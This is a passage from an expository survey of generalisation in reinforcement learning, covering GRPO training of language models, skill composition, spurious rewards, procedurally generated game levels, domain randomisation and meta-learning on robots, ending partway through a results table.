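Researchers at NVIDIA tested whether other experiments had stopped training too early. Their method, prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), has to keep the policy from settling on a few answers, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how they allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens and dropped problems that the model always or never solved. They also kept a small KL penalty and periodically replaced its reference with a recent copy of the policy. Sampling more randomly delayed the loss of variety but did not prevent it.

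The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles, which came from a collection also used in training. These gains show that a policy can keep improving for a long time, but pass@1 does not measure whether its strategies are new. The model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it started with more strategies than an ordinary base model. A later reply to Yue and colleagues, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), argues that training with a curriculum, a planned order of problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

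### Combining known skills

Tasks whose parts the experimenter controls give a cleaner test of novelty. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used artificial functions that transform strings. One function might reverse a word and another might repeat it, and a composed problem applies one to the output of the other. The datasets cover fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on single functions or pairs, and include tests that chain eight functions. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models can learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. The artificial setting makes it unlikely that a model is recalling solutions from pretraining, but the model could still have learned the general idea of nesting functions from ordinary computer code.

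Later experiments suggest that the model needs some examples of combined skills before reinforcement learning can improve how it combines them. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested arithmetic problems with three to five linked parts. Reinforcement learning helped considerably if the model had first seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, it gave no improvement, although the model could solve each part separately. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of four string functions. Direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on composed examples reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50% with half the token budget of the direct method.

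*Select and Improve* describes its result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. The difficulty of the first composed problems may explain the difference. If a model sometimes solves a pair by chance, reinforcement learning can reward those successes, but the model may almost never solve a chain of four.

The same approach has had mixed success outside artificial tasks:

- *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Training on pairs raised accuracy on triples from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.
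- In *OMEGA* (2025), models often exceeded 69% on separate mathematical skills after training, but nearly always failed on problems that needed two of them together. They also stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of solution.
- *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that programming skills did combine, perhaps because a program can join two modules without a new idea. Problems with a qualitatively new kind of motion to simulate still stayed near zero.

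A longer problem may need only more of the same steps, so solving it does not prove that a model has recombined its skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) separated problem length from recombination using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of operations. Trained models solved problems with more numbers and also produced tree shapes absent from training. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to struggle with trees whose right-hand branch was much deeper than the left. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) returns to the string functions and tests only combinations absent from both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It attributes the success of reinforcement learning on unfamiliar problems to models reusing familiar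 steps in new combinations.

A model that produces a new combination after reinforcement learning may already have been able to produce it beforehand. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, checked this with pass@k on two language benchmarks. In one of them, SCAN, a model translates commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into actions, and the hardest test uses longer sequences than any in training. Fu and Liu compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which started from a supervised warm-up because training from scratch was unstable. With a simple right-or-wrong reward, GRPO raised pass@1 on this test from 11.0% to 18.6%, but pass@10 was almost identical, at 23.8% for both methods. The model had mostly learned to answer correctly on the first attempt where it could already do so within ten.

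Training on tasks that combine skills may be more useful than training on each skill separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them.

### When the reward carries no information

If training mainly makes existing behaviour more frequent, even a poor reward might help. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding incorrect answers by 24.1, and rewarding at random by 21.4.

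The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* uses clipping, the limit GRPO places on each change in a token's probability, to explain why random rewards tend to make common habits more common. With random rewards, updates that raise and lower a token's probability should cancel out on average. But once the probability has passed the limit in either direction, only updates that move it back towards its starting value take effect. If the limit is 20%, a token that starts at 90% can fall below the lower limit of 72%, but it can't exceed the upper limit of 108%. Clipping can therefore correct its probability upwards but not downwards, which tends to increase it.

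Nathan Lambert, a co-author, explains in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that one useful habit of this Qwen model is reasoning by writing computer code, and that its accuracy rose as it did so more often. Under spurious rewards, the share of answers that used code grew from about 65% to over 90%. Other models have different habits, and amplifying them may not produce more correct answers. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* reports that the rewards that worked for Qwen often gave no gains for Llama3 or OLMo2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

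Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that this and similar papers underestimated the models' scores before training, and that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt containing a few worked examples. A follow-up by Shao's team, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, supports part of this objection. Changing the prompt alone raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4%, close to the gain from random rewards. A large gain on one Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. A fair test needs other model families and a well-chosen prompt for the untrained model.

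### Changing what the model knows beforehand

Developers can also widen the range of strategies before reinforcement learning, in an extra training stage after pretraining called mid-training. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, solve about 7,000 grade-school problems in up to 64 different ways. Their prompts described approaches from the mathematician George Pólya, such as working backwards or splitting a problem into parts. They kept solutions that had the right answer and followed the requested approach, trained the model on them, and then applied GRPO.

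The table gives average pass@64 on six harder mathematics benchmarks. STaR is an earlier method that trains a model on its own correct solutions without asking for different approaches.

| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 44.2% |
| STaR | 46.3% | 45.7% |
| 16 approaches per problem | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| 64 approaches per problem | 48.2% | 47.6% |

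Without preparation, reinforcement learning reduced pass@64, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but after preparation with 16 approaches it did not. RRV and colleagues suspect that 16 worked best because GRPO also used groups of 16 attempts, so each group could include most of the approaches.

They also offer a mathematical reason. If the model gives a token a probability of 1 − ε, the expected change in that probability after one update is roughly proportional to ε². If N tokens are equally likely, the expected change for each is roughly proportional to (1/N)(1 − 1/N). The first value is 0.0001 at 99% confidence and the second is about 0.19 with four equally likely tokens, so a confident model barely responds to an update. When an attempt fails, a model with several likely continuations also shifts most of the probability lost by the one it tried to the other likely ones, which may lead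 it to switch approach partway through a solution.

The solutions fit this account, although the sample is small, with one solution for each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. A language-model judge found more than one approach in 7 solutions (23%) after mid-training with 16 approaches, and in 17 (57%) after reinforcement learning.

Solving each problem in several ways helped more than adding problems. With the same number of training examples, 463 problems each solved in 16 ways gave results about 7% better, in relative terms, than 7,408 problems each solved once. But when RRV and colleagues used varied solutions with wrong answers, the model did worse on all six benchmarks than with no mid-training.

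The benefit also appeared on tasks outside mathematics. On a test of assigning people to teams from a written story, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered accuracy from 25.7% to 23.5%, while the model with 32 approaches scored 39.1%. RRV and colleagues do not report that model's score before reinforcement learning, so the improvement may have come from mid-training alone.

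## Tests on unseen game levels

A strategy that earns reward in training may depend on details of the training levels. Until about 2018, researchers seldom checked for this because they usually tested game-playing agents on the same games used in training, so a high score on an Atari game could come from skill or from a memorised response to each familiar screen.

### How researchers found that agents memorise

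In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on one set of mazes and tested them on another. Agents that all earned the highest possible reward in training could perform very differently in the new mazes. Many researchers had relied on randomness, such as random starting positions, to discourage memorisation, but it did not reliably prevent or reveal it. A random start only puts the agent on another square of a familiar maze, and a network has enough capacity to memorise what to do in every square. One hundred five-by-five mazes contain 2,500 squares, while even a small network has tens of thousands of parameters.

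Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many levels an agent needs to train on before it stops memorising them. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin at the far right. As in Procgen, each level comes from a random seed, so the experimenter can reserve some seeds for testing. The team trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and a gap remained even at 16,000. The agent with unlimited levels did best on new ones.

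*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended this test to other kinds of game with Procgen, a suite of 16 games. Agents memorised small training sets in almost all of them, and some games required as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. In several games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised the score on the training levels. Variety can therefore help an agent learn a game as well as discourage it from memorising. The usual test uses 200 training levels, so it measures how well a method generalises when memorising is easy.

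### How the remedies act on the policy

Training on more levels helps because fewer shortcuts work on all of them. Suppose each level requires one choice between left and right, and an irrelevant detail, such as a cloud in the background, has an even chance of matching the correct choice. The detail has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching in every one of ten levels. If the network can detect a million such details, nearly 1,000 of them will predict every choice in ten levels, but only about one will do so in 20 levels. Real networks can also combine details, which gives them many more possible shortcuts, so they need far more levels than this.

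Image augmentation adds variety without new levels. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues pasted randomly coloured rectangles over the screen. A policy that relies on one small patch of the image then loses reward whenever a rectangle covers that patch. The designer has to know which alterations leave the correct action unchanged. Mirroring a CoinRun screen, for example, would change the correct action because it swaps left and right.

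Regularisation changes how the network learns rather than what it observes. An L2 penalty discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to react strongly to a rare detail. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so that no decision can depend on a single part. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network using averages over the current batch, which also adds some noise. Cobbe and colleagues found that all three, like augmentation, improved performance on new CoinRun levels.

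Deeper networks did better on new CoinRun levels, and larger networks did better on new Procgen levels and needed less training, even though larger networks can memorise more. How much a policy memorises therefore depends on the features its network learns as well as on capacity, and those features depend partly on which situations the agent visits in training.

### Situations the agent could have visited

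An agent that has learned a good route usually stops visiting other parts of the level. This does no harm if the agent always faces that level from the same start, but a test may begin somewhere else. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, call a state reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it from a training start. If an agent trains in one maze from the north-west corner, the south-east corner is reachable, even if the agent never goes there. The same corner in a maze with different walls is unreachable, because no action can change the walls.

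The benefit of exploration for reachable tests follows from their definition. An agent that starts in a reachable state can only get to other reachable states, so a policy that acts optimally in all reachable states will also act optimally in every reachable test. But such a policy could have memorised an action for each state, so success on these tests need not involve generalisation in the usual sense.

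Weltevrede and colleagues tested both reachable and unreachable situations in a small grid of four rooms connected by doorways. The agent could turn left, turn right or move forward, and it trained from 40 starting situations. For the reachable test, they changed only the agent's position and direction. For the unreachable test, they also moved the doorways to an arrangement absent from training.

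The agent learned with DQN, which stores past moves in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. At first, all of the agent's moves were random, and this share gradually fell to 1%. The team varied how long the decline took, from 50,000 to 500,000 steps, and made the buffer large enough to keep every move. Slower declines filled the buffer with more varied experience. They hardly affected performance in training, but they improved results on both test sets.

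Practice cannot explain the result on unreachable states, since the agent could not have visited them in training. Weltevrede and colleagues traced the result to the network's internal features. They froze the image-processing layers and the next layer, then trained a new final layer using only the narrow routes taken by fully trained agents. The rebuilt network matched the original agent's performance in training and on new levels. Networks whose frozen layers came from more varied training also did better in the tests. In terms of the linear policy described earlier, exploration had improved the features x, and narrow data were then enough to learn useful weights θ.

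*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how this can happen. The agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training contexts has a different starting arm and background colour. On the best routes, the agent meets only four of the 16 combinations of arm and colour, so it can learn a rule such as "on blue, go down". This rule earns full reward in training but gives no guidance on a white background.

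The ends of the arms are connected, so an agent that wanders can visit every arm with every background colour. A rule based on colour gives the right direction in only four of these 16 combinations, while a rule based on position works in all of them and also on a white background. An ordinary PPO agent solved the four training contexts but did not consistently succeed with new colours. An agent that explored at the start of each episode did significantly better.

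Exploration here has much the same effect as image augmentation, because the agent faces the same decision against different backgrounds. With exploration, the designer doesn't need to know in advance that colour is irrelevant. But the agent only sees variation that it can reach through its actions. If every training level had the same background, more exploration would not show whether the colour mattered.

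### Exploring first, then solving the level

Explore-Go, the method in that experiment, changes where the agent starts during training. At the beginning of each episode, a separate policy ignores the reward and explores for a random number of moves, up to K. The main agent then takes over and tries to solve the level from there. It learns only from its own moves, so the method works with on-policy algorithms such as PPO. In tests, the agent starts normally, without the exploration phase.

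Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, discard the exploratory moves because these can give DQN wrong training targets. DQN estimates the value of a move partly from its own estimate of the reward the agent can get afterwards. Suppose a move gives no immediate reward and leads to a state where the best action is worth 0.2, but the agent has rarely tried that action and estimates 0.9. With a discount of 0.9, the move gets a target of 0.81 instead of 0.18. Exploration produces many such errors because it often takes the agent to states where it has not learned how to continue. The network may have to learn new false patterns to fit these errors.

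Both effects appeared in Four Rooms, a standard environment with the same layout as the small grid. Adding a few random moves to DQN's replay buffer slightly improved performance on new levels but made the estimated values less accurate. Explore-Go corrects those estimates by letting the agent follow its own policy from each unusual start to the end of the episode.

In the main comparison, agents were trained on 200 contexts and then tested on 200 unreachable ones. Explore-Go improved the test performance of both DQN and PPO, even though its exploratory moves counted towards the training budget. The team also tested a method from Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) in which several copies of the agent explore to different degrees throughout training. Those agents visited more of the available states and actions than the Explore-Go agents, but their value estimates were less accurate and they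 did worse on new levels. The same was true of a DQN agent with a much larger exploration bonus.

These comparisons suggest, but do not prove, that varied experience helps most when the agent also learns the right response to it. Explore-Go changes both the agent's starting states and the accuracy of its estimates, and Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated the two effects. Explore-Go also helped in ViZDoom, where the agent has only a first-person view of a labyrinth, and in simulated control tasks. Most of these tasks involve reaching a particular place or position, so the evidence is weaker for other kinds of objective.

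Results on Procgen were much weaker. In the earlier paper, Weltevrede and colleagues trained PPO agents on the usual 200 levels, with up to 200 exploratory moves per episode, and tested them on 100 levels drawn from the full range. Explore-Go appeared to improve performance in three of the 16 games (Bigfish, Plunder and Starpilot) and worsen it slightly in two, with no significant difference in the other 11. In those three games, other objects move even if the player does little. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploration policy rarely reached interesting new states in the other games. If so, the method depends on solving a hard exploration problem first, and its success in Four Rooms is weak evidence that it will help in more complex games.

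### Copying one policy into many

A developer can also improve a policy after reinforcement learning through distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of the trained policy (the teacher). Earlier experiments had found that the student sometimes does better than its teacher in new contexts, possibly because the teacher's training targets kept changing as it improved, while the student learns from fixed ones.

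Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy that averages the outputs of several students trained to copy the same teacher. The students start with different random parameters and learn to match the teacher on the training states, but they may differ from one another elsewhere. Averaging cancels part of that random disagreement. Distillation needs only one reinforcement learning run, to train the teacher, whereas LEEP, described earlier, trained each of its policies by reinforcement learning.

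The theory concerns contexts that differ by a symmetry, such as a rotation. Suppose a robot arm has to bring its hand to a target, and its shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around that target. Rotating the whole scene does not change how the joints should move. The agent trains with the shoulder in a few evenly spaced positions, and the test may use any position. For N students, Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε,

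loss in new contexts ≤ L_R / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_T(1 + L_π))] × (κC₁ + C₂/√N)

The loss is the difference between the best possible return and the return of the averaged policy. L_R and L_T limit how fast the reward and the next state can change with the state or action, and L_π limits how fast the students' actions can change with the state. C₁ and C₂ depend on the network and the data, and C₂ also depends on ε. κ is the furthest a new context can be from the nearest training context. For rotations, it equals 2 sin(d/2), where d is the largest possible angle to the nearest training position.

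The proof starts with an infinite number of students. In a new position, their average action can differ from the correct one by at most κC₁, because rotating the scene gives a training state where they all match the teacher. A finite group adds a sampling error that shrinks with √N. The fraction at the front converts action errors into lost reward. Adding students reduces only the second term in the brackets, so even an infinite group can fail if the training contexts cover too little of the circle.

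The result requires infinitely wide networks, a teacher that acts optimally in every training context, and γL_T(1 + L_π) < 1. With γ = 0.99 and L_T = 1, L_π must be below about 0.01, so the students' actions could hardly vary with the state. Weltevrede and colleagues note that the bound may be too loose to be useful for estimating actual performance. They draw two practical rules from it, to train several students and to use data that are as varied as possible, and they test these rules separately.

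With the robot arm, they could vary the number of training positions directly. The table shows the results for a single student and the value of κ given by the formula.

| Shoulder positions in training | κ | Return in training | Return in new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

The training score barely reflects these differences. With four positions, averaging 10 students raised the return in new positions from 0.78 to 0.86, and averaging 100 raised it to 0.98. Doubling the number of positions helped a single student more than averaging it with 99 others did.

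New contexts are not always available, so Weltevrede and colleagues also tried collecting more varied data from the existing ones. They gave each of four training contexts a different random arm pose and shoulder position. A student that learned only from the teacher's attempts in these contexts earned 0.39 in new ones. Adding twelve starting poses raised this to 0.48 when the poses completed the rotational symmetry, and to 0.49 when they were random. The data therefore did not need to follow the symmetry exactly, which makes the rule about variety more useful than the theorem behind it.

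Four Rooms has no obvious symmetry of this kind. The teacher was a PPO agent trained with Explore-Go for 8 million steps on 200 contexts. It scored 0.92 in training and 0.74 in new contexts. Groups of ten students did better in new contexts than single students, and both did better when the data included states beyond the teacher's usual routes. Groups of ten students trained on data from Explore-Go did significantly better than the teacher. Collecting the data took about 12% more steps than the teacher's training. Each student took about ten minutes to train, while the teacher took two hours.

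The students need to learn the actions the teacher would take, not just copy the actions recorded in the data. In one dataset, half of the states came from a policy that explored without trying to reach the goal. Distillation worked well on this dataset because the teacher could still supply its own action for each state. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions, so it did badly, since half of those actions came from the exploring policy.

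### What a held-out level measures

If the test levels are a random sample from the same generator as the training levels, a policy's success rate on them estimates its success rate on all the levels that generator can produce. A policy that solves 74% of 200 new levels will solve roughly 68% to 80% of all possible levels, with 95% confidence. This holds only if the researchers have not used the test levels to choose their settings. In Four Rooms, Weltevrede and colleagues developed their methods on 40 separate contexts and used the 200 test contexts only for the final evaluation.

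The estimate applies only to levels from the same generator. Every CoinRun level has the same physics, the same controls and a coin at the right-hand end. A policy with a perfect score on new levels might fail if the agent jumped half as high, and its training did not require it to learn any task other than reaching the end.

Tests on held-out CoinRun levels can't show whether a policy has learned to go to the coin or to the right-hand end of the level. The generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, so both goals produce the same behaviour and reward in every level. Only a level that breaks this pattern can separate the two, and a later experiment created such levels by moving the coin.

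## Agents that adapt to new conditions, in simulation and on robots

New game levels usually keep the physics of the old ones, but a robot may have to deal with a slippery floor, a heavier load or a worn motor. An agent can learn a single behaviour that works tolerably under all these conditions, or it can work out the current condition and adjust to it.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room whose floor may be wet or dry. Creeping takes ten seconds on either floor. Walking takes five seconds on a dry floor but ends in a fall on a wet one. A robot that can't tell the floors apart should always creep, but one that can detect a slip in its first step needs to creep only when the floor is wet, which saves nearly half the time on dry floors.

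### Training across randomised conditions

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many versions of a simulator. Before each episode, a program draws new values for properties such as friction, mass and lighting. The designer hopes the real world will fall within the range of these versions, or close enough for the same behaviour to work.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a vision network on simulated images to estimate the position and orientation of a Rubik's Cube. Without randomisation, its average orientation error was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. Training with randomisation raised the error on simulated images to 7° but reduced it on real images to 8°.

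Randomising physics has another drawback, because the best movement often depends on the physics. In *RMA*, a paper on walking robots, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) criticise domain randomisation for producing overly cautious policies, such as one that always makes the robot creep. This criticism applies mainly to policies without memory. If a policy can use what just happened, training on varied physics can also teach it to adjust.

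The ranges are hard to choose by hand. Narrow ranges may exclude the real robot's properties, and if the ranges are too wide from the start, the policy may never earn enough reward to learn. Akkaya and colleagues therefore developed automatic domain randomisation. Training starts with one simulated environment, based on measurements of the real robot. The algorithm then sets one property, such as friction, to the upper or lower limit of its current range and tests the policy there. It widens the range if the policy does well enough and narrows it if the policy does badly. By the end of training, gravity in the simulator varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. Policies trained with fixed ranges learned more slowly, and wider fixed ranges slowed them further.

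### How a fixed network can learn during a test

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to learn quickly in new contexts. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, did this with a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory that it updates at every step:

new memory = f(old memory, observation, last action, last reward, whether the episode has ended)

The memory is a list of numbers, and the network chooses its next action on the basis of it. Training proceeds as follows:

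1. A program draws a context, such as a maze with a hidden target, and clears the network's memory.
2. The agent makes several attempts in that context. It returns to the start after each one but keeps its memory.
3. The learner adds up the reward from all the attempts and updates the network's weights to raise the expected total.
4. The program draws another context and clears the memory again.

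During a test, the network's weights stay fixed but its memory changes as it receives new information, so it can act differently on its second attempt. The agent learns about its current context by following a procedure contained in the weights, and its memory holds what it has learned so far.

Counting the reward over all attempts makes exploration worthwhile. Suppose one of two switches earns 1 point per press, the other earns nothing, and the agent has six attempts. If each switch is equally likely to be the one that earns points, always pressing the left switch earns 3 points on average. Pressing left once, then changing only if it fails, earns 5.5. Memory gave the agent with two doors the same advantage, but here it is spread over several episodes. The designer needs no separate reward for exploration, according to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the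 field.

Duan and colleagues first tested the method on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. With five machines and ten choices, the network won 6.7 times on average, compared with 5.0 for random choice and 6.6 for the Gittins index, a mathematical strategy designed for such problems. With 50 machines and 500 choices, the network won 439 times and the Gittins index 464. The same kind of network matched the Gittins index when the team trained it to copy that strategy's choices, so the network could represent a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning had found.

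In a second test, the agent had to find a target in a maze from a first-person view. It trained on 1,000 small mazes with two attempts at each. In new small mazes, its successful routes averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second. In larger mazes, they averaged 180 steps and then 152. The agent did not improve with further attempts, and it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best of several training runs with widely varying results, so they show that such learning is possible but not that the method is reliable.

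### A robot hand with a memory

Akkaya and colleagues combined automatic domain randomisation with a recurrent policy to control a five-fingered robot hand holding a Rubik's Cube. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to carry out those turns without dropping the cube. The policy trained only in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years.

The team tested each policy on the real hand ten times with the same randomly generated scramble, which required 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best policy completed at least half of the sequence in 60% of trials and all of it in 20%. With only ten trials, the true rate of full completion could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. In these trials, cameras tracked the cube's position and sensors inside it measured the angles of its faces. When the policy relied on cameras alone, it completed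 half the sequence in 20% of trials and never finished it.

The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips under each condition, although the policy had not trained under any of them. The team did not measure success rates in these tests, so they don't show how often the policy could tolerate such disturbances.

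Experiments in simulation give stronger evidence that the policy was adapting. Across 10,000 trials, the average time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds within a trial, to about 4 seconds. The team calculated these times only from trials with 50 successful flips. Otherwise, the average might have fallen simply because the policy failed early in the hardest environments.

Clearing the policy's memory partway through made the next flip slower, and then the policy sped up again. Nothing else had changed, so the memory must have contained something useful. A sudden change in the physics also slowed the policy and made it more likely to fail. Disabling a joint partway through made failures jump and then decline, but the policy never did as well as when the joint had been broken from the beginning. Its memory may still have reflected the intact hand, or it may have had less time to adjust.

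Akkaya and colleagues then trained a separate network to predict physical properties from the policy's memory. At the start of an episode, its predictions of whether the cube was larger or smaller than average were no better than chance. Within about ten seconds, more than 80% were correct. For the cube's weight, only 50–60% were correct, perhaps because weight matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly. The policy thus stored the information that helped its task, although no one had trained it to identify sizes or weights.

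### Legged robots that estimate the ground

A walking robot has less time to experiment because a few bad steps can damage it. Kumar and colleagues' method, rapid motor adaptation, splits the work between two networks and trains them one after the other.

The first network learns to walk in simulation by reinforcement learning. Another part of the system compresses 17 numbers that describe the environment, including the friction and the load, into eight, which the network receives as input. Training to maximise reward makes these eight numbers encode whatever helps the robot choose its movements, so they do not have to correspond to physical properties.

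A real robot has no direct access to the friction of the ground, so the second network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the robot's movements and commands over the past half second. If a leg moves less than commanded, for instance, the robot may be carrying a heavy load. The correct numbers are available in simulation, so this network can be trained by supervised learning. Kumar and colleagues had the robot walk using the network's own estimates during this training, including the poor early ones. Otherwise the examples would have come only from smooth walking and would not have prepared the network for a stumble.

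The finished system ran on a small four-legged robot without further training. The robot crossed sand, mud, tall grass and hiking trails without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 70% of trials going down steps on a trail, and in 80% on piles of cement rubble and pebbles. The simulated terrain was varied but included no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground.

The walking policy could cross simple surfaces such as concrete without the second network, so adaptation mattered most on difficult ground. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single network that received the whole recent history directly. In simulation it walked unnaturally and performed poorly, so receiving the history was not enough for that network to learn to use it well.

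### What physical trials can reveal

A simulator can test a policy only under conditions that its designers have modelled. Before attempting the Rubik's Cube, Akkaya and colleagues used the same hand for the simpler task of turning a block to a series of target positions, up to 50 in a row. The table gives the average number of targets reached. The first two policies trained for the same time with the same computing power, while the third trained for much longer with much more computing power.

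| Randomisation in training | In simulation | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

With equal training, policies trained on hand-set ranges scored higher in the simulated test than policies trained on automatic ranges, but on the robot the automatic ranges worked about five times as well. The simulated test used hand-set conditions, so depending on those conditions did not lower a policy's score.

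Physical results can also become outdated. An earlier policy from the same laboratory had averaged 18.8 targets on the robot, but it averaged 4.0 when the team ran it again after changes to the hand and the simulation.

But physical trials are slow and reveal less about causes. Akkaya and colleagues ran ten per policy on the real hand, compared with 500 in simulation. On a real robot, friction, motor wear and camera errors all act at once, and researchers can't reset one while holding the others fixed. The team therefore ran its experiments on memory in simulation, and the evidence that the real hand adapted in the same way is indirect.

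Since 2025, researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. Developers usually train these models first to imitate recorded demonstrations, so that they are skilled enough to earn some reward when reinforcement learning begins. Their knowledge of words and objects may help them follow an unfamiliar instruction, but it doesn't include how slippery a particular floor is, so they still need varied training or some way to infer the physics.

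### Thousands of worlds and a few attempts

The robots in these experiments each learned one task under varying physics. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced DeepMind's XLand, which also varies the task. XLand is a simulated 3D space in which a program generates landscapes, objects and multiplayer games. Agents were trained in successive generations, and each generation learned partly by copying the best agent from the previous one. The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of new tasks, and people could not do those tasks either. This research focused on how well agents did new tasks without practising them first.

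*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) extended XLand to test learning over several attempts. It added rules that transform objects. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The program could hide all or part of a rule, so the agent had to discover it by experiment. Combining landscapes, goals and rules allowed more than 10⁴⁰ tasks.

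Their agent, AdA, used the same basic method as RL² but with a much larger network. In training, it had one to six attempts at each task, and each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after every attempt, but AdA kept its memory. In tests, it had up to 13 attempts, and it improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. In one task, it tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently.

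People and AdA also attempted 30 new tasks that the researchers had designed by hand. Both improved with repeated attempts, and AdA improved at least as fast as people, especially over the first few. The comparison is a weaker measure of their absolute skill, because the human players reported delays in the game. People could solve one task that AdA could not, which required using one object to move another, a situation that was extremely rare in AdA's training. AdA could solve some tasks that people could not, probably because those tasks required very precise control.

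Bauer and colleagues changed parts of the system to find out what made adaptation possible:

- **Memory.** An ordinary recurrent network did not adapt successfully. Adding attention, which lets a network look up particular past moments, recovered most of the performance of AdA's Transformer, the type of network used in language models.
- **Number of attempts.** Agents trained with up to six attempts stopped improving after 13. Training with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory allowed improvement to continue for more than half an hour. A longer memory did not help unless training also included more attempts.
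- **Scale.** Larger networks did better, particularly when they had more attempts. But the largest, with 265 million parameters in its Transformer, did worse than one with 23 million when both learned from scratch. It overtook the smaller network only after copying a small teacher during the early part of training.
- **Curriculum.** Most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. Two methods of selecting tasks near the limit of its ability both did much better than random selection.
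- **Variety.** Agents that could train on 25 billion tasks did better on new ones than agents with 200 million, and the difference was greater for larger networks.

These results come from one training run per variant, although Bauer and colleagues found little variation between runs of AdA. The results suggest that the ability to adapt requires a combination of a large memory, many attempts and suitable tasks. They don't show how much this ability depends on XLand, since even the hand-designed tasks used XLand's objects and kinds of rule.

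### When it helps to give the policy the context

*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) tested whether a policy does better when it is given the context, such as the friction or the rules, than when it has to infer it. The study compared three agents on four simulated tasks. One received no information about the context, and another received the exact value that varied. The third inferred the context from recent movements, using a network trained together with the policy. The table gives a measure of total reward during training, in thousands, averaged over ten runs. Scores are comparable only within a row.

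| Task | What varies | Hidden | Given | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Time between steps | 287 | 284 | 286 |
| Swing up a pendulum | Length | −116 | −81 | −79 |
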